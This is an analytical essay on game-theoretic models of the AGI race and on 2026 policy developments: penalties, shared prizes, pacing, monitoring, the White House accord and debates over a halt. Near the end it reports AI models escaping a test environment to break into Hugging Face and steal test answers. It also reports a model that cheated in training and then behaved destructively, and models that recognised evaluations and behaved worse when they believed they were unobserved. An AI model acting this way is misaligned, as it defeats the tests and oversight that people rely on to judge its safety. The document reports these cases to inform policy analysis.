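*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) corrects the condition Tan's paper gives for this range to exist. If the second player gets nothing, the range exists whenever there is any chance of catastrophe. Even a 99 percent chance of alignment only narrows the range to values between 1.01 and 2.02.

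A lower chance of alignment delays deployment only slightly. If it falls from 80 to 50 percent, the players deploy at a value of 2 instead of 1.25, because they are less likely to get the prize. The value at which deployment would be worth its risk rises much more, from 26.25 to 102.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would slow the race. It might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but a larger D doesn't change when they deploy, except that players who each think their own AI is the safer one deploy sooner. A warning shot would help only if it led governments to change what the players gain by deploying first.

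### If the rival might wait

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately. Tan justifies this by saying the race is already under way, so each player takes its rival's acceleration as given. In the RAND model, by contrast, countries choose their pace before the race begins, and a large enough danger can make joint restraint stable.

The assumption has to hold almost exactly. Suppose that if one player waits, there is only a probability r that the other deploys, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting then has an expected cost of r(1 − p)D, and deploying first is better when

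V > (I + (1 − r)(1 − p)D)/p.

With the same cost and chance of alignment as before, the players deploy above these values:

| Chance that the rival deploys if one waits | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

In the first row, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. But if the rival has just a 5 percent chance of waiting too, a catastrophe ten times as bad makes the players wait even when the prize is more than five times as large.

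Deterrence also returns if the rival is certain to deploy, but a little later. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. If it takes 24 months to reach 80 percent, it takes about 28 to reach 85. A player who expected its rival to use those four extra months would expect to lose 15 by waiting, instead of 20. It would deploy first only if V was above 7.5, or above 63.75 if the loss from a catastrophe was 1,000.

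Tan's calculation omits this effect because it compares the two payoffs at a single moment. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future work and says the result is about the endgame. The calculation is a good argument that two rivals with finished systems and no trust in each other would both deploy, but a much weaker one about the preceding years, when waiting can give both sides time to make their AI safer.

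### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. One is to make the first player pay a penalty if its AGI turns out to be misaligned. Only the player who deploys pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. If the penalty is M, deploying first is better only when V is above

(I + (1 − p)M)/p.

A penalty of 100 raises the threshold in the example from 1.25 to 26.25, the value at which the prize is worth the risk to the player who wins it. But the other player bears the same risk, so V has to be at least 51.25 to cover both players' expected losses. Raising the threshold to that level takes a penalty of 200. Tan calls this the double liability rule because the penalty is twice each player's loss from a catastrophe.

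Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so Tan would make developers put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

The penalty in the formula applies only if a developer's AGI is misaligned. If a developer instead loses its deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, the deposit can be much smaller than that penalty. In the example, a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200.

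Even the smaller amount would be impossible to raise if D stood for the end of humanity, and Tan accepts that full liability is realistic only for severe accidents that people would survive. A partial penalty still helps a little. For example, a penalty of 10, which the developer pays only if its AGI is misaligned, increases the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75.

Tan's other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause. If the second player gets a share b of the value of an aligned AGI, the threshold becomes I/((1 − 2b)p). A share of 25 percent raises the threshold only to 2.5, and a share of 40 percent raises it to 6.25. The threshold doesn't reach 51.25 until the share is almost 49 percent.

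The two remedies work much better together. If the second player gets 40 percent, a penalty of 36 is enough to raise the threshold to 51.25. If the winner keeps everything, the penalty has to be 200. Even a penalty of 36 may be too large for any developer to pay.

Kapelko objects that these remedies need enforcement, and there is no world government to provide it. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary body that would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would join because they would gain more from sharing than they paid.

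But the sharing would also bring AGI closer, so the research has to improve safety by more than the deals harm it. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research also makes AI more capable, expanding the scheme doesn't help. The proof that the scheme eventually removes Tan's dangerous range also assumes that the second player gets some share of the prize. If the winner would otherwise take everything, someone would still have to enforce a different division.

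### When pacing is stable

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a catastrophe can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which can grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

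Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. Two firms that are level with the threshold can pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying safe. By slowing from 1 to g, each firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but gains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. Pacing together is therefore better than racing together if the hazard is above

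(1 − g)(α − β).

A leader whose rival races whatever it does gets no such compensation. If it slows to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, and it stays safe only until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α.

These conditions are exact when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If it grows with the distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally costly. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1:

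| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | only pacing |

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms face something close to an assurance game. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold, and the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader slows to half the racing speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

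If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead. Its payoff, relative to its initial profits, is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. If the follower also slows down once it has caught up, the leader's payoff is 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if the follower doesn't respond and raises it by about 7 percent if the follower does. The leader should try it if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will respond.

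In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader earns money from its lead for as long as it keeps it and has to give up more before the two are level. With the same numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead does better by continuing to race than by letting the follower catch up straight away. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bigger lead usually makes the leader more willing to pause, because it can pause and still probably win.

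The leader would be more willing to slow down if the follower agreed to stay the same distance behind. If both advanced at 0.5, the leader's payoff would be 0.4, whatever the size of its lead. But the follower would then be tempted to catch up, since it could do so without crossing the safety threshold.

#### Why the two models disagree

Tan's cancellation also appears in one case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when two firms are level and one of them will never slow down. The other firm then races too, because slowing wouldn't reduce the danger if its rival will push the most capable AI above the threshold anyway.

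The leader's own AI sets the level of danger, so by slowing down, the leader can keep that danger at zero until its rival catches up. A firm that is tied with its rival may also slow down if it expects the rival to do the same. Tan's model excludes both possibilities because each player makes a single irreversible decision and expects its rival to deploy immediately.

The present race looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies release one AI system after another and can change speed between releases. If one company were about to deploy a system that would give it permanent dominance, Tan's model would fit better. An agreement that works while AI is improving gradually could therefore fail near the end of the race, when one more advance might decide the winner.

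#### Starting too late

Firms that have already gone well past the safety threshold may keep racing, even when pacing is stable for firms that start at the threshold. To become safe again, they would have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, and the danger would continue while they waited.

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged and a discount rate of 3, as in the example. Two level firms will stop and wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, they would pass that point after racing for 0.12 units of time. A hazard of 2 would raise the limit only to 0.14 units. In this model, preventing a race is much easier than ending one that has been going on for a while.

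The firms in the model care only about profits, so in a catastrophe they lose only their future profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. The model also requires firms to discount future profits faster than those profits would grow in a mutual race. This is a strong assumption for an industry growing as fast as AI, and such high discounting makes firms less willing to give up profits now for safety later.

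Cooperation between such firms can be dangerous. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each firm accepts some danger during its rival's turn because it expects a profitable turn of its own. An agreement that suits the companies could therefore expose the public to more risk than pacing would.

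### Harder alignment has two opposite effects

Alignment can be difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model because AI above the threshold is very dangerous (a high hazard) or because safety research is slow (a low g). A higher hazard makes pacing more attractive. Slower safety research makes racing more attractive, because pacing firms have to develop more slowly and give up more profit. With α = 2 and β = 1, and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold, the stable outcomes are:

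| Speed of safety research (g) | Hazard of 0.6 | Hazard of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | only racing | racing or pacing |
| 0.5 | racing or pacing | only pacing |
| 0.75 | only pacing | only pacing |

Suppose g is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.6, and researchers then discover that alignment is harder than they thought. If the discovery doubles the hazard, racing stops being stable. If it instead halves the speed of safety research, pacing stops being stable. If it does both, racing and pacing both remain stable, so either outcome is still possible.

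Slower safety research also makes a race more dangerous when the hazard grows with AI's distance from the threshold, because that distance then grows faster. This gives firms more reason to pace, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, the extra loss from pacing always matters at least as much. Warnings about danger can therefore fail to slow a race if they also convince companies that safety is a very long way off. A warning is more likely to help if it comes with a credible plan for speeding up safety research.

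Faster safety research makes racing less likely to be stable but may not rule it out. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, there is still some level of danger at which a mutual race is stable, even when safety research almost keeps pace with full-speed development. Firms may still need to persuade each other to slow down even when they would lose very little by doing so.

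Neither effect covers alignment that fails however long people work on it, because the model includes no danger at or below the threshold. Suppose a hazard of 0.2 remained there. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6 above the threshold, pacing would lower the hazard by only 0.4, less than the 0.5 needed to make it worthwhile, so only racing would be stable. A total halt might then be better for everyone, but it would have to be better than both options in the model.

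### How much can rivals hide?

Fudenberg and Koh also model capabilities that companies keep hidden until release. In this version, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival responds by racing too, but it can't catch up, so the cheater keeps the extra profits until a catastrophe happens.

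Below the lower dividing line, pacing fails even if the lag is very short. Above the upper one, it can survive any lag, because the danger would deter a firm from racing even if nobody were watching. Between the two, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. These are the values with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that doesn't depend on distance:

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
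|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

The lags are in the model's own units of time and can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly AI raises profits, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers. When the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing, even a short period of secrecy can make cheating worthwhile. Hiding capabilities lengthens the actual lag, which may then exceed the limit in the table.

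Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track their internal progress. This would help even companies that intended to pace, since each would know that cheating could quickly restart the race. But transparency doesn't remove the incentive to race against a rival that is already racing, and mutual racing remains stable at every lag in this version.

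One weakness of this version is its assumption that an internal model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. A very capable AI could escape human control while its developer was still testing it or using it for research. If so, a secret race would be dangerous from the beginning, and outside evaluators would matter for detecting the danger as well as discouraging cheating.

Tan is more worried about what rivals might do with the information they get from monitoring. Early in a race, monitoring could show the leader that its rival was far from AGI, so the leader could spend more time on safety. Near the end, the laggard could learn from monitoring that it was about to lose everything, and might then deploy an unsafe system before the leader finished. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that a laggard who sees the leader pulling ahead still has something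 to lose.

The two views of monitoring are compatible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits, so it has a reason to avoid a catastrophe, whereas in Tan's model coming second is worth nothing. The more a firm can expect to keep after losing the race, the safer it is to let that firm see how far behind it is.

### How much faster does competition make the race?

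Gan estimates the size of the effect in a November 2026 model of three competing labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they follow a common rule that sets their research effort to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

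Gan traces the difference to two causes. Labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier, and each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals.

Together, these make a lab very reluctant to slow down. By finishing a month later, it loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. Its own AI produces only a third of the industry's danger. It therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay at all three labs would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to another, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough. (When the danger is small, a point of hazard is roughly a percentage point of risk.)

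Gan then removes each cause separately:

| | Computing power used to make AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts the full danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs act separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

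Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the labs already count the full danger from their own research, the risk is down to 33 percent before the contest is removed, so removing it accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Gan averages the two shares and attributes about 65 percent of the reduction to the contest.

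The two causes have a large combined effect because they multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger from its speed needs only a third as much reason to go faster, and the contest gives it a strong reason.

These figures are more useful for showing how the causes interact than for measuring today's race. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. Discounting and ignored danger could not explain such a high share by themselves, so the contest has to be strong in the model. The 75 percent risk from full-speed development comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that risk is 25 percent instead, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

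The common rule also nearly halts capability research. Labs can finish in 69 months with so little of their computing power only because that power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the period. If the labs could delay by no more than 12 months, the best rule would have them use 7.7 percent of their computing power for capability research. The risk would then be 47 percent, which is much lower than in a race but still very high.

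One lab can do much less by itself. If it alone cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that binds all three. A lab would therefore do more good by getting its rivals to sign a moderate rule, if it could, than by restraining itself severely. If all three labs limited capability research to 10 percent of their computing power, the risk would be 52 percent.

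Making the prize depend less on speed could also help. If a head start gave a lab half the advantage, the labs would slow down enough to lower the risk from 75 to 49 percent. This supports Tan's case for reducing the gains from being first, although Gan's labs compete for commercial leadership, which is easier to share than military dominance.

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published all their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would face the full danger from its own work because its discoveries would make every lab's AI more capable. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out, so a policy that slowed American labs could speed up a race between countries.

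### What the White House accord changes

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. Each company that signed it agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

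The accord is voluntary and, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, keeps the United States on a course of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open whether the commitments will later become law. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that administration officials have since met the signatories, so the government is at least following up on the audits.

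In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, but it could make the race safer by leading labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customer services. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

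More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research taught the labs 25 percent more about safety, the risk would fall to 63 percent at their original speed. But the labs speed up because the danger is lower, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The risk still falls, but only to 66 percent.

Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much the accord will reduce the risk. The figures are also based on the assumption that an audit has no direct effect on speed. If a company had to pass an audit before training or deploying its next model, failing would delay it, and the accord would act partly as a speed limit. For that, the auditor would need the power to stop a company, which an accord without penalties is unlikely to provide.

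A rule on speed would require the companies or the government to set a common pace, which raises questions of competition law. Gan argues that regulators can distinguish agreements about research pace and safety standards from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless. Inspectors would also have to check that every lab complied, since a lab that secretly sped up would improve its chances of winning.

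## Why do people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about racing?

Elon Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", but his company xAI is competing to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that he has indicated he takes part because he thinks ASI would happen without him. If he is right, the basic models support his decision to compete, because staying out achieves little when a rival is certain to build ASI. Someone equally afraid of ASI who thinks rivals would stop can reasonably decide to stay out.

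Three camps assume different inputs to the models. None puts a number on every input, so some entries in the table are inferences from what their members propose.

| Input | Stay ahead and use the margin | Halt by agreement | Prepare for any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | real, but not the likeliest result | too high to accept, even at 10 percent | left open |
| Safety work needed | short enough to fit within a lead | possibly decades | left open |
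| Lead | can last if rivals can't get chips or steal models | about six months, so too short to help | may not bring a lasting advantage |
| Harm if the rival wins | very great, perhaps permanent | matters less than who loses control | defences can limit it |
| Chance that an agreement holds | low | good enough with inspections and enforcement | the plan doesn't depend on one |

### The case for staying ahead

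Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a lead and spend part of it on safety, regards controlling superhuman AI as an unsolved but solvable problem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called misalignment a real risk but rejected the argument from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable. He argued that training seems to give models a wide range of humanlike motives instead of a single goal to pursue at any cost, and that predictions based on theory alone have often failed. He thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively.

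Amodei was much less hopeful about slowing down, which he called untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going because nobody could make them stop. He wanted laws to restrain American companies and chip controls to restrain China. In a separate statement on American AI leadership, he wrote that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a bigger threat to America's lead than state regulation.

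One advantage of this plan is that it doesn't require China's consent. If alignment takes a year and chip controls can give the leader that much time, the leader can do the work without trusting anyone. But chip controls are unlikely to be enough if alignment takes 20 years.

### The case for a halt

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. Signatories didn't have to agree on a probability of catastrophe, because the statement requires developers to prove that superintelligence is safe. The models don't include a requirement for public support, but that requirement could keep the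 ban in place even after researchers had solved alignment.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a treaty to carry out such a ban. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think alignment could take decades, so no lead is long enough. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on it.

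The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, so training for it would no longer be monitored. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards ASI, although they dislike restricting research.

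They admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, delay benefits and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason to want nobody to build ASI yet, but a government would still have to decide what to do if its rival refused to stop. In that case, they propose sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the rival's project.

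### The case for preparing for either result

Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on any route to AGI, and it draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

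In the models, successful defences would make losing less harmful. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of building if one's own side doesn't. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even risk is 55 percent. If defences make losing no worse than nobody building, it falls to 18 percent. Preparing for a rival's victory could therefore make restraint easier, although that isn't what Frelinger and Mueller set out to do. Such defences would probably help less against an ASI that had escaped everyone's control.

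### How much of the dispute is about danger?

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as saying that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent. If a catastrophe is still nine times as bad as a win is good, the break-even risks calculated earlier range from 10 percent, for a halt that both sides trust, to 82 percent, for a side that strongly expects its rival to build and fears defeat as much as extinction. In every one of these cases, someone who puts the risk at 90 percent should stop and someone who puts it at 2 percent should not.

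Two people can agree that building AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and agree on the value of every outcome, but still disagree about racing because they expect different things from the rival. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good. A person who sees a 20 percent chance that the rival will build anyway should stop, because the break-even risk of catastrophe is 14 percent. A person who sees a 50 percent chance should build, because the break-even risk is then 25 percent.

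### What changed during 2026

#### June: less time

Anthropic called for the option to pause because AI was speeding up its own development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its systems. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven. They gave no probability of catastrophe. The factor in the decision that changed most was the time available for safety work, which shrinks if AIs begin to build their successors.

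Favaro and Clark also treated the chance of an agreement as something people could improve. A pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic promised to help develop ways to verify a pause.

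Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Taken at face value, this means that Anthropic sees the race as an assurance game, though a company that intended to cheat would have reason to write the same thing. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Its promise now depended on what other developers did.

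Amodei's view of the evidence also changed. In January he favoured starting with laws that make companies disclose their tests and safety practices. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had clearly arrived. He now wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, with stronger measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

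#### July: a failure outside the laboratory

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The breach seems to have made the danger more vivid, at least for Altman.

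A week later, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the means to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown. That is easier to support than a slowdown, because someone who puts the risk at 5 percent may still want the option to slow down in case that estimate rises. Signing is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous someone thinks AI is. By one count in Zvi's article, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, though the signatories included many senior researchers.

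Another comment that Zvi quotes concerns a less discussed factor, which is how much alignment research a pause would allow. Its writer used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers. They now think a six-month pause might be decisive with today's agents, though it would have achieved little when AI was primitive.

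#### September: more companies willing to slow down

In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

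On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes and attacks its key sentence, "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined.

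This was a large change from January, when Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. An agreement among American companies now looked more likely, but one with China, the obstacle he had stressed earlier, did not. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

#### November: what to measure

OpenAI next proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, as well as how fast its capabilities grow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman still considered it imperative to build smarter AI, so they were proposing to pace development rather than halt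 it.

They were trying to improve the chance that an agreement would hold, which requires labs to measure the same thing. Pachocki had already suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any shared measure would have to be hard to game, because a lab that can become more capable without changing its score can keep racing while technically complying with the agreement.

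### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some critics suspect that the companies calling for caution want protection from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing approval rules that makers of generic drugs can't afford to meet. On this view, a federal power to block models that failed safety tests would hurt developers of open models most. Others point to Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock market listing, made days before its June call for a pause. An analysis from Fudan University describes how observers linked the two.

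According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies. The transparency laws it supported in California and New York do exempt smaller companies. An expensive test that every developer must pass, by contrast, favours large companies, while a limit on the most capable models restrains the leader and lets others catch up. A company's financial motive is a good reason to check its claims about danger, but it doesn't make the danger smaller.

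Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a test of whether a company that says it wants a slowdown is sincere. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he thinks a company that did should accept this restriction. It would prevent the leader from pulling further ahead, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A second lab could use the best model to overtake the first, and then the two could swap places.

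Another objection is that slowing down would let China win the race. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear this, partly because China's open-weight models are closing the gap. The objection is strong against an American slowdown that China doesn't join but much weaker against a verified joint one, so critics who reject both must also believe that China would refuse or cheat. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing doesn't guarantee an American victory either.

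Restraint also has a downside that simple models omit when they value "nobody builds" at zero. About 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. A government that expected a pause to cause a financial crash would have to fear catastrophe more before it agreed to pause.

### The probabilities people give

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in a journal in 2025, but its 2,778 participants answered in 2023. Besides the median risks of 5 or 10 percent already mentioned, they gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They answered before AI wrote most of the code at leading labs and before the Hugging Face breach.

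People who expect AGI at different times will disagree about whether there is time to finish alignment without a pause. Forecasts of its arrival have quickly moved earlier in recent years. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect it within a decade and a few maintain that it is already here. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

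Scher and colleagues report that in 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 percent. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, then even at the bottom of Amodei's range, a halt that both sides trust would be as good as racing. His opposition in January to slowing down therefore makes more sense as distrust of rivals than as confidence in alignment.

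None of these figures quite fits the models. Amodei's covers any civilization-scale catastrophe, which could include misuse as well as loss of control. More importantly, a single figure doesn't show how much racing adds to the danger. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20 percent and thinks a race is 80 percent likely. That could mean a 24 percent risk with a race and 4 percent without one, or 20 percent either way. Preventing the race would remove most of the danger in the first case and none in the second.

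### What tests show about alignment

The two sides interpret the same experiments differently. Anthropic found that after a model cheated in training, against instructions, it began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The company solved this by telling the model that cheating was allowed in those exercises. Amodei takes such cases as evidence that developers can fix each problem once they know about it, though he worries about how many they haven't found. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that if developers can't stop models from cheating, lying and falling for users' tricks, they are unlikely to solve the harder problems that ASI will bring.

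We can't work out the probability of catastrophe from test results, even good ones. Suppose one AI broke out of its test environment in 40 percent of scenarios and its successor did so in 4 percent. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't mean a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, because a small violation in a test may be harmless and an AI that passed every test could still cause a disaster once it was more capable.

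Models can also recognise tests. According to Amodei, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations before its release. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it, and the model behaved worse.

This means a government can learn much less from a good result. Suppose its credence that alignment is hard starts at 30 percent, and a model would pass a set of tests 97 percent of the time if alignment were easy. If the model would pass only 30 percent of the time if alignment were hard, a pass should lower the government's credence to 12 percent. But if the model recognised the tests and would pass 90 percent of the time even if alignment were hard, a pass should lower it only to 28 percent. In the earlier illustration, a trusted halt was worth keeping if this credence was above 14 percent,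 so only the first result would change the government's decision.

Better evidence could come from tests that a model can't pass just by behaving well. Anthropic already examines the internal workings of new models for signs of deception before releasing them. Amodei hopes this will reveal how a model might act in situations nobody can safely test, but he also wants other safeguards because no single method is reliable enough.
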